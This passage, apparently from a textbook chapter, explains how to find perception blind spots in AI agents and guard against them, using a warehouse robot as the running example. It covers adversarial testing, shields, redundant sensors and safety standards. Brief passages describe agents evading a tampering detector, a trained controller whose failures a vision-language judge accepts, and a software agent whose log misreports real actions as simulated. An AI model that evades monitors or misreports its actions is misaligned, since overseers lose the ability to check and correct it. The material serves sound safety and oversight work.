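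An adversary learns slowly when the agent it is testing almost never fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often. During the agent's training, they recorded each starting situation and whether the agent failed. They used these records to train a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they repeatedly drew a batch of random starting situations and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, until the agent failed.

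The table gives the expected number of attempts needed to find one failure, taking the median of five agents.

| Simulated task | Random testing | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing without falling over, for a humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Random testing would take about three days to find a failure in the humanoid. The predictor took six minutes, after 70 minutes of training. Even 300,000 random attempts, more than were used to train the humanoid, would have about a 7% chance of finding no failure.

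Concentrating on hard situations inflates the failure rate, but a tester can correct for this by weighting each result by the situation's share of normal use divided by its share of the test. Suppose 10% of real encounters happen in the dim aisle and the rest in the main hall, but a tester runs 100 trials in each. If the detector misses 70 people in the aisle and one in the hall, the raw miss rate is 35.5%. With a weight of 0.2 for the aisle and 1.8 for the hall, the corrected rate is (70 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8) / 200 = 7.9%. Using a correction of this kind, Uesato and colleagues could reliably estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three in 15,000 attempts, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

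The method assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the finished one. This may not hold if training has steered the agent towards blind spots. Early in training, the warehouse robot might endanger people mostly in the main hall, so a predictor trained on those failures would send testers there instead of to the dim aisle. The records of failure must also come from ground truth, because a predictor trained on the robot's own log will learn that the dim aisle is safe.

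Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the situations in which the agent had failed during training. One humanoid agent didn't fail in any of them, although it still had other weaknesses. Passing a test made up of old failures is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

### Learning from people's corrections

Sometimes situations that call for different actions look the same in the agent's input. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, it has no way to represent an ambulance, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. They call the agent's representation of a situation a blind spot if it covers at least one real situation in which the agent's action is unacceptable. By this definition, the dim aisle is a blind spot if the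 robot would pass even one picker there at full speed.

Their method finds these situations in five steps:

1. The agent learns its policy in a simulator.
2. It acts in the real environment while a person watches and interrupts unacceptable actions. An interruption labels the situation "unacceptable", and an action that the person allows labels it "acceptable".
3. Software combines the labels for all situations that look the same to the agent.
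4. A classifier learns from the combined labels to predict blind spots among situations that nobody has labelled.
5. When the agent later reaches a predicted blind spot, it asks a person for help.

A situation can be unsafe even if it has many "acceptable" labels. If a picker is kneeling in the aisle on 5% of trips, a person who watches 20 trips has a 36% chance of never needing to interrupt. If people demonstrate the task instead of correcting the agent, the labels can also flag safe situations, because the software records a possible blind spot wherever the agent would have acted differently from the person, even if both actions are fine.

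The researchers combine the labels with the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates how reliable labels are without the right answers. It first averages the labels for each situation to estimate whether it is a blind spot. From these estimates, it works out roughly how common blind spots are, and how often blind spots and safe situations receive each label. It then uses those rates to revise the estimate for each situation, and repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing much.

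Suppose the method estimates that 10% of situations are blind spots and that each label for a blind spot has a 30% chance of being "unacceptable". For a safe situation, that chance is 5% if the labels come from demonstrations and zero if they come from corrections, because a person has no reason to interrupt an acceptable action. The table gives the probability that a situation with five labels is a blind spot.

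| "Unacceptable" labels out of five | From demonstrations | From corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 100% |
| 2 | 62% | 100% |

A majority vote would class all of these situations as safe.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple games, with a program simulating the person. In one, the agent catches falling fruit but can't tell good fruit from bad. When the labels came from randomly chosen situations, the classifier's F1 score on those situations was at least 0.83. When they came from realistic corrections, the score was 0.48 or 0.64, depending on how strict the simulated person was.

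In the other game, based on Flappy Bird, an agent that never asked for help averaged −316 points with the more lenient person, and one that always asked averaged 13. With a classifier trained on corrections, the agent asked 14% of the time and averaged −125. When the classifier was trained on demonstrations instead, with the person later checking each disagreement, the agent averaged −373, which was worse than never asking.

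Demonstrations did badly partly because an expert stays away from danger, so the labels don't cover what the agent would do near danger. A careful driver steering the warehouse robot by hand would pass every picker slowly, and nobody would learn how the robot behaves near pickers on its own.

The classifier can predict only blind spots that correlate with something the agent observes. The warehouse robot can't recognise a kneeling picker, but it can detect darkness and which aisle it is in, so it could learn to ask for help in certain dark aisles. The person who corrects it must also notice the picker in time to interrupt, so a mannequin would be safer than a real picker in these trials.

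### Testing whether the agent seeks the misses

Finding a blind spot doesn't show whether training has steered the agent into it. To test this, developers can run the trained agent and a scripted policy with fixed routes on the same deliveries, and use an independent reference to compare their miss rates. Suppose each has 1,000 encounters with people:

| | Scripted policy | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
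| Missed in the main hall | 9 of 900 | 8 of 800 |
| Missed in the dim aisle | 70 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Overall miss rate | 7.9% | 14.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 6.2% to 9.6% | 12.6% to 17.0% |

The difference is 6.9 percentage points. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two miss rates and *n* as the number of encounters for each policy, its 95% interval is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

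or 4.1 to 9.7 points. This formula assumes that encounters are independent, but a robot may pass the same kneeling picker five times in one shift. A tester should therefore calculate the interval by resampling whole shifts, as Agarwal and colleagues did with whole scenes. If 1,000 encounters hold only as much information as 250 independent ones, the interval doubles in width, to between 1.4 and 12.4 points.

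Both policies have the same miss rate within each place, so the overall difference comes entirely from where the trained agent goes. The agent may favor those places for reasons unrelated to the blind spot, such as a shorter route or popular goods in the aisle. A difference in speed could also matter, because a faster robot gets fewer images of each person. The tester can rule out some of these causes by giving both policies the same orders and picker positions, and by comparing encounters at similar speeds.

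Another explanation is that the agent has eliminated the easier cases. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that places a cube in a tray, while a vision-language model judges from a camera image whether it succeeded. In a "hover" failure, the arm is still holding the cube above the tray floor. The researchers compared attempts by an untrained controller with attempts by one trained only on successes that the simulator had confirmed. As a control, they also refitted the controller to all its attempts, including the failures.

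| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hover failures | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training raised the judge's miss rate on hovers by 18.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 28.1 over 20 training runs. The judge's verdicts were not used in training, so the controller was not rewarded for fooling it. After training, more of the remaining hovers were below the tray's rim, which can hide the gap under the cube from the low camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. The controller used the same height settings whether or not it let go of the cube, so learning to release cubes lower probably lowered the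 hovers too. Refitting alone accounted for about 10 of the 18.9 points.

A warehouse robot could show the same pattern. If it learned to keep clear of people in the main hall, its encounters there might fall from 900 to 300 while those in the aisle stayed at 100. It would then miss 73 of 400 people, or 18%, which is a higher rate than the scripted policy's but fewer people. Testers should therefore report misses per delivery as well as per encounter. This explanation doesn't fit the table of 1,000 encounters, where the trained agent missed 148 people on the same deliveries on which the scripted policy missed 79.

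The aisle might still attract the robot even if the detector worked there. To check, the tester can add a control group of robots whose training includes no misses, as in the simulator test proposed earlier. If these robots also have 20% of their encounters in the aisle, the misses are not what attracts the original robot. If they have only 11% there, the misses probably explain much of the difference. A single training run may settle on a route by chance, so each group needs many runs, like the 20 that Guan and colleagues used.

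### Feeding failures back into training

Once a search has found failures, developers can train the agent on them. In 2016, Christiano described an idealised procedure for this called learning with catastrophes, where a catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once. Before each real task, software runs the agent in every possible environment, and a judge examines the transcripts. If a transcript contains a catastrophe, the software adds that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. The agent begins the real task only when the search finds no catastrophes.

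With a competent learner, this process eventually ends, but the search is far too large to carry out. If an agent can receive any of ten observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to check. Christiano considered replacing the full search with an adversary that controls the environment and wins by causing a catastrophe. Each time it wins, the agent trains on the transcript. The real task begins after the adversary has failed in a fixed number of games in a row. However, an adversary that wins one game in 100 still has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Christiano didn't expect this approach to work on its own.

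The procedure also needs a reliable judge. Training can't correct a failure that the judge overlooks, so the judge needs more information than the robot's list of detections. In a simulator, the judge can use people's true positions. For very capable agents, Christiano proposed using a team of people and AI systems as the judge, but that team would need a solution to the informed oversight problem. There must also be some policy that avoids catastrophe whatever happens. For the warehouse robot, driving slowly wherever its detector is unreliable is such a policy.

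Gleave and colleagues tried one round of this kind of training. After the runner trained against the adversary, the adversary won only about 10% of the time, but the runner had lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. A runner that trained against both kept more of its skill, though the normal blocker still won 57% of the time, about nine percentage points more than before. The researchers then trained new adversaries, which beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. The new adversaries won by tripping the runner up instead of confusing it, which suggests the training had fixed the original weakness.

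Training on worst cases can also give a robot new kinds of error. For *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a robot that follows a person and obeys hand gestures. They trained versions of its gesture network on images altered to cause mistakes, with each colour value changed by at most one or two steps out of 256, too little for people to notice. Over seven real-world scenarios, the ordinary network and the one trained on one-step changes each made two errors that affected the robot's behaviour. The network trained on two-step changes made 18.

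A second network steered the robot using laser distance readings. The researchers also trained three networks that provably obeyed a rule against driving forward when the readings showed an object within 20 centimetres, each under a stricter form of the rule. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, and the other three completed five, four and none. But contrived readings could make the ordinary network drive towards a large object 10 centimetres ahead.

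The gesture errors were spread across the scenarios. With the two milder rules, the steering failures occurred only while the robot was driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covered, such as a narrow hallway. Lechner and colleagues call errors confined to one kind of situation conditional errors. In a person detector, a conditional error would be a new blind spot, so developers need to repeat the whole search after each round of training.

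The experiment involved one robot, fewer than 3,000 training examples for each network, and artificial worst cases. More recent training on realistic failures has had better results. Zhao and colleagues trained three robot models on the models' own successful attempts in difficult scenes, and mixed in some of the original training data so that the models wouldn't forget it. This made them more robust to unfamiliar simulated scenes. However, a robot can't learn this way from a scene in which it never succeeds.

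Training a detector on simulated people can make it perform worse if the simulations are unrealistic. *BodyBridge* (2026) added about 900 generated images to a detector's training data and tested it on real road scenes. The images with the most accurate body poses made almost no difference, while less accurate versions lowered its score by 1.0 to 3.9 points out of 100. Agarwal and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their rendered workers would improve detection on real construction sites.

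### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is evidence only about the scenes it tried. Before their training experiment, Guan and colleagues tested the same judge on a prepared set of outcomes. With the low camera and the tray, the judge accepted no failures, so they classed that setup as having no blind spot. But every hover in the prepared set was above the rim, and the judge later accepted nearly all the hovers below it.

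Testers can measure how well a search finds blind spots by planting some. For example, they could make the detector ignore people in one posture under one kind of light, without telling whoever runs the search. If the search finds nine out of ten planted blind spots, its true success rate on blind spots of that kind could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Naturally occurring blind spots may be harder to find, because testers can plant only what they have thought of.

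Random tests can put a statistical bound on how often a detector misses people. If it misses nobody in 3,000 independent random encounters, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about one in 1,000 for encounters like those. An adversarial search that finds no misses gives no such bound, because the tester usually doesn't know how likely the search was to try each kind of scene. The bound from random tests applies only while conditions stay the same. New lighting, different work clothes or further training of the robot can produce encounters that the test didn't cover, so operators also need to monitor the robot once it is running.

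## Separate sensors and checks while the agent is running

Even a thorough search won't find every blind spot, so a robot needs safeguards that still work when its detector misses someone. A designer can start with the rule.

### Detecting people or confirming a clear path

A robot can follow the rule "stop if a person is detected" or the rule "move only where the space is confirmed clear". Both have the same effect when everything ahead is in full view and the robot recognises it correctly. When the robot lacks information about the space ahead, only the second rule keeps it from moving there.

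| What is ahead | Stop if a person is detected | Move only where the space is confirmed clear |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor in full view | Full speed | Full speed |
| A person the detector recognises | Stop | Stop |
| A person the detector misses, but a distance sensor registers | Full speed | Stop |
| Floor hidden behind a pallet | Full speed | Slow enough to stop before the hidden part |
| Anything, with a dead camera that yields an empty list | Full speed | Stop |

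The second rule slows the robot down. Suppose a stack of bins hides all but the next metre of floor. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so from a speed of *v* it needs 0.3*v* + *v*²/2 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second, that is 2.6 metres. To stop within the visible metre, it must slow to about 1.15 metres per second.

Even that is too fast if a person might walk out from behind the bins. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers part of the metre while the robot brakes, which lowers the safe speed to about 0.26 metres per second. At that speed, the robot takes nearly eight seconds to travel two metres, instead of one second, so ten such corners would add more than a minute to every trip. A fixed sensor that covers the hidden floor would save most of that time.

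The rule also causes needless stops. If a sensor checks the path ten times a second and wrongly reports an obstacle once in every 1,000 checks, the robot stops unnecessarily every 100 seconds on average. Operators then have a strong reason to weaken the rule. Uber added its one-second delay before emergency braking because of false alarms like these.

A designer can combine the two rules by having the clearance check set the robot's maximum speed and allowing the person detector only to lower it. If the detector misses someone, the robot still can't go faster than the clearance check allows. But that check can also be wrong. For example, a laser scanner that sweeps a flat plane 20 centimetres above the floor detects a kneeling picker's body, but not a hand resting on the floor in front of the picker.

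### What makes a second channel independent

A channel is the whole path from a sensor to the brakes, including the software and power supply. A second channel helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first.

Using sensors that rely on different physics is a good start. A laser scanner supplies its own infrared light, so it works almost as well in an aisle too dim for a camera, though thick dust can stop both from working. Two cameras with different software may share more weaknesses than their makers expect, because Alcorn and colleagues found that networks trained on the same photographs tend to fail on the same poses. Two person detectors would also share a blind spot if both teams had filtered kneeling people out of their training images.

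The channels also need separate power supplies and computers, because a frozen computer stops every program that runs on it. Feng and colleagues divide a robot into four layers, from its sensors and motors up to its cloud services, and emphasise that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. They recommend hardware safeguards that can block an unsafe command while the robot is carrying it out.

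Finally, the agent shouldn't control where the second sensor points. A camera on a robot's arm points wherever the policy moves it. A scanner bolted to the chassis is better, although the policy still steers the chassis and a tall load can block the view. A sensor on the ceiling is out of the robot's control, but it needs a reliable link to the brakes, and the robot should stop if that link fails.

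### How often both channels miss

Suppose each of two channels misses one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a million encounters. Now let *β* be the share of each channel's misses that come from a cause that makes both fail. With *p* as the miss rate of each channel, the chance that both miss is approximately

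*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Joint misses per million encounters |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

With a share of 5%, the common cause accounts for 50 of the 51 joint misses. Removing all the other misses from both channels would prevent only one joint miss, and adding a third channel with the same weakness would do no better. Engineers gain far more by finding the common cause, which might be a dirty window that covers both sensors.

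The share also depends on where the robot goes. Suppose both channels miss 10% of people in a dusty aisle and nobody elsewhere, and 1% of encounters happen in that aisle. Each channel then misses one person in 1,000 overall. If their misses within the aisle are independent, both miss the same person 100 times per million encounters (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001). If the robot's policy shifts so that half of all encounters happen in the aisle, this rises to 5,000 per million, although neither sensor has changed. When two channels share a blind spot, an agent that tends to enter it can undo much of the benefit of the second channel.

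### Shields

A shield is a safety check that holds a list of actions judged safe for each possible state of the world. The policy can choose any action on the list for the current state, and the shield blocks all others.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, define the list by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. An action is allowed if the agent could follow it with choices that keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state within those steps at or below a limit *λ*. They prove that an agent that starts in a safe state and always obeys such a shield reaches an unsafe state within *n* steps with a probability of at most

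1 − (1 − *λ*)ⁿ

The proof assumes that the shield always leaves at least one action available. The bound also weakens quickly as a run gets longer. Over 30 steps, it is 26% if *λ* is 1% and 96% if *λ* is 10%.

Earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available in the same state. They always allowed at least one action, but they gave no overall guarantee, because in some states even the safest action is very dangerous. A fixed limit avoids this problem but creates "stuck" states, in which the shield allows no action.

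The more serious assumption is that the agent knows the true state. A shield for the warehouse robot would allow full speed in the state "nobody within two metres" and forbid it in the state "picker within two metres". When the detector misses the kneeling picker, the shield applies the rule for the first state and allows full speed. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to a robot that can mistake one state for the other.

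### A shield for uncertain perception

Scarbro and colleagues address this by giving the shield a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. They tested the idea on a simulated version of aircraft taxiing, in which a small wheeled robot with a camera stands in for the aircraft and must stay near the centre line. There are 15 safe states, made up of five ranges of distance from the line and three ranges of heading. The agent can steer left, steer right or go straight. The method has five steps:

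1. The researchers place the robot at random on the taxiway and save 5,500 images with its true position and heading. They train a neural network on some of them and keep 15%, or 825 images, for calibration.
2. For each calibration image, they check how much probability the network gave to the true state.
3. They choose a cut-off that the true state would pass in about 95% of cases. In the simplest version of this technique, called conformal prediction, the cut-off might be a probability of 4%.
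4. When the robot is running, the software keeps every state to which the network gives at least 4%. If new images resemble the calibration images statistically, this set contains the true state at least 95% of the time.
5. The shield looks up the allowed actions for every state in the set and permits only those that appear on all the lists.

For example, if the robot could be near the left edge or on the centre line, the shield permits only actions that are safe in both places. If the robot could be drifting off either edge, turning in either direction would be unsafe in one of the two cases, so the shield may not permit any action.

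The researchers calculated how likely the robot was to fail, get stuck or finish in runs of up to 30 steps. They compared the new shield with an ordinary one that trusts the network's best estimate. The robot never got stuck with the ordinary shield, but the new shield generally made failures less likely. With sets calibrated to 95%, the robot could also finish more runs safely than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets grew so large that the robot often got stuck and finished fewer runs.

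Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck robot could take another picture, halt or call a human operator. Halting is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but not for a car in fast traffic. Designers can also use frequent stuck states before deployment to see where perception is too poor for the task.

The intended guarantee would be modest even if it held. With at least the calibrated probability, a permitted action would leave some way to keep the risk over the next five steps below the limit, optimistically assuming that perception is perfect from then on. Scarbro and colleagues present this as an aim, not a proven result, because the calibration data don't match the situations that a shielded agent visits. They have no bound yet for a whole run with imperfect perception.

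### When the agent leaves the calibration data behind

The 95% is an average over situations like those in the calibration data. Suppose 2% of a warehouse robot's calibration images come from the dim aisle, where the set contains the true state only 40% of the time, compared with 96.1% elsewhere. The overall average is then 95%. If training leads the robot to spend half its time in the aisle, the average falls to 68%, and if the robot works only there, it falls to 40%.

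This can happen even if the agent isn't drawn to blind spots, because the shield changes which actions the agent takes and therefore what it encounters. Scarbro and colleagues propose running the shielded agent in simulation, collecting new calibration data from the places it visits, recalibrating, and repeating, but they leave testing this to later work. If the agent is still learning, each round could push it from one blind spot into another, so the process might need many rounds. It also requires the true state for every new image, which the agent's own perception can't supply.

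*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead measures errors separately for each true state, using test data to calculate a range of plausible error rates. How often a detector misses a picker in the dim aisle doesn't depend on how often the robot goes there. As the agent moves, the software tracks how likely each state could be, given everything observed so far and any error rates within those ranges. The shield permits an action only if the probability that it is acceptable is high enough even in the worst case.

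Suppose a picker in the warehouse is nearby half the time, and the detector, which never raises false alarms, reports that nobody is there. The shield allows full speed only if the chance that a picker is nearby is at most 5%. The table uses the same kind of 95% interval as Scarbro and Mangal.

| Test encounters in this place | Plausible miss rate | Highest chance that a picker is there |
|---|---|---|
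| None | 0% to 100% | 50% |
| 10, with none missed | 0% to 31% | 24% |
| 100, with 70 missed | 60% to 79% | 44% |
| 1,000, with none missed | 0% to 0.4% | 0.4% |

The robot can run at full speed only in the last place. A lack of test data is enough to slow it down in the first one, without anyone having to discover that the place is dangerous. This reverses the incentive in the original scenario, because the robot now loses time wherever its detector is poor or untested.

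The protection depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. If "picker in the main hall" is one state but the detector is blind from one angle, the agent can still choose that angle, and the detector's miss rate will then be far above the measured range. New lighting or work clothes can also change the error rates after the tests.

Scarbro and Mangal compared their shields with the conformal one on the same simulated taxiing data, with 200 runs of up to 20 steps for each setting. With the conformal shield at its safest setting, 12.5% of runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and 2% finished. With the strictest of the new shields, 32% failed, 46% got stuck and 22% finished. At the setting that finished the most runs, the conformal shield finished 25%, and nearly all the rest failed. A simpler shield that used single estimates of the error rates finished 38%.

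These results are poor in practical terms, and they show how little a shield can do when perception is this ambiguous. In a pole-balancing task where observations almost identified the true state, 97% to 99% of runs finished without getting stuck with every shield. The strict method was also practical only for the two smaller problems, which had 16 and 50 states, and a real warehouse has far more. Its formal guarantee also weakens over time. If every permitted action has at least a 95% probability of being acceptable, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even if acceptable actions never cause harm.

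### Alarms for disagreement and unfamiliar images

Comparing two channels can reveal when one of them misses a person. Suppose each channel misses a person in one of every 1,000 encounters, and 5% of those misses have a common cause that makes both channels fail. At least one channel then misses the person in about 1,949 of every million encounters. In 1,898 of these, the other channel detects the person, so software can detect the disagreement. In the remaining 51, both channels miss the person, and neither shows any sign of the miss.

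The robot should slow down as soon as its channels disagree, and people can investigate later. Waiting to find out which channel is right would repeat the delay that made the Uber car brake too late. But disagreements are often harmless, because a laser scanner registers every pallet, and a radio tag on a picker's vest may register through a shelf when the picker is safely in the next aisle.

A count of disagreements over several weeks may be more useful than any single alarm. In the original scenario, logged slowdowns fell as the robot shifted its routes towards the dim aisle. If every picker had worn a reliable tag, cases where a tag was within two metres but the detector reported nobody would have risen from 79 to 355 a week. The operator would have known that something was wrong and where. But the operator shouldn't turn these alarms into a training penalty, because training could then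 steer the robot towards places where both the detector and the tags miss people, much as Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to evade their tampering detector.

Software can also raise an alarm when an image differs greatly from the training images. This helps with dense fog, a cracked lens or a kind of machine that the robot has never encountered. It works less well for a picker kneeling in a dark aisle. If the training data contain thousands of dark, empty aisles, an image in which the picker is barely visible may be too similar to them to trigger the alarm. The alarm may also become less sensitive over time if engineers keep adding the robot's recent images to the set that defines what is normal, since each visit to the aisle adds more images of it.

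Confidence scores have a related weakness, because a detector can report high confidence and still be wrong. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* finds that current robot demonstrations offer no general guarantee that perception is calibrated, which would require a robot's stated confidence to match how often it is right. A high score is therefore weak evidence that nobody is there, though a low score is still a good reason to slow down.

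### Comparing the log with an outside record

A record made independently of the agent can reveal misses that trigger no alarm. ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), written for agricultural robots, has testers count missed and false detections, measure the final distance at which the robot stops, and match video to the sensor log. An operator could repeat this check on a small sample of working shifts.

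A small sample is enough to catch a big change. If reviewers choose 50 of the warehouse's 1,000 weekly encounters at random, they should find about four misses before the robot changes its routes and about 18 afterwards. But they must choose the encounters from the outside video, not from the robot's log.

A similar comparison works for software agents. The outside record could be a list of network connections, kept on a machine the agent can't alter. If the agent has logged its task as a simulated exercise but the list includes traffic to a real company, an overseer has reason to stop the agent without first working out what it believed.

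### What the standards require

According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, requires a protective stop, which halts the hazardous movements that a protective device is meant to control. By default, this function must meet performance level d, the second highest of five reliability levels, but a designer can choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment. Since September 2026, manufacturers that follow the standard have also been presumed to meet the EU safety requirements it covers.

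These levels concern how reliably the control system works. A reliable circuit will still pass on an empty list of people if the sensors miss someone. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from the automation company KEBA, lists a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour as one of the accepted options, or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. The robot in the quiet warehouse missed 19 people in 10,000 hours without any component failing, which is more than 4,000 times as often.

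The IEC 61496 series sorts non-contact protective sensors into types. *Relationship between the type of an ESPE and the SIL/PL* (2015), from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), matches Type 3 to performance level d. The type covers more than electronic reliability, because optical performance, the surroundings and the principle of detection also limit how much protection a sensor can give. DGUV criticises manufacturers who had advertised a high safety rating based on the hardware alone.

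IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) covers protective laser scanners, which use their own infrared light to detect objects in a defined zone. The minimum detectable size is between 30 and 200 millimetres, and a scanner rated for 200-millimetre objects may miss an outstretched hand. The standard doesn't cover complex classification of objects, so such a scanner can trigger a stop without recognising a kneeling picker as a person. Its tests include interference from other light, reflections that take several paths, and interference between two scanners of identical design, which is a possible common cause of failure. It doesn't cover outdoor use.

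ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the standard closest to the warehouse scenario, covers driverless trucks and autonomous mobile robots. It defines a "virtual bumper" as a non-contact sensor whose signal can make the truck stop, slow down or change its path, and it includes tests of whether the truck detects people. It also sets requirements for preparing the area where the truck works, because the condition of that area strongly affects safety.

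Test objects can't represent every posture. ASTM (2022) describes the test objects in a US vehicle standard, including one representing a torso lying on the floor and another representing a standing leg, both coated in flat black as the worst case. A scanner that detects both would probably detect a kneeling person too, since it responds to size and reflected light. The same inference would be unsafe for a neural network that processes camera images, because it may have learned to recognise standing people far better than kneeling ones.

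Many robots fall outside these rules. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes public areas.

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design, including its perception, isn't good enough for the situation. The Tempe crash is an example, because the car's software reported no sensor failures. The standard directs developers to look for hazardous situations they haven't yet identified, and to keep looking after the vehicles are on the road. It leaves developers to set and justify the level of risk they will accept.
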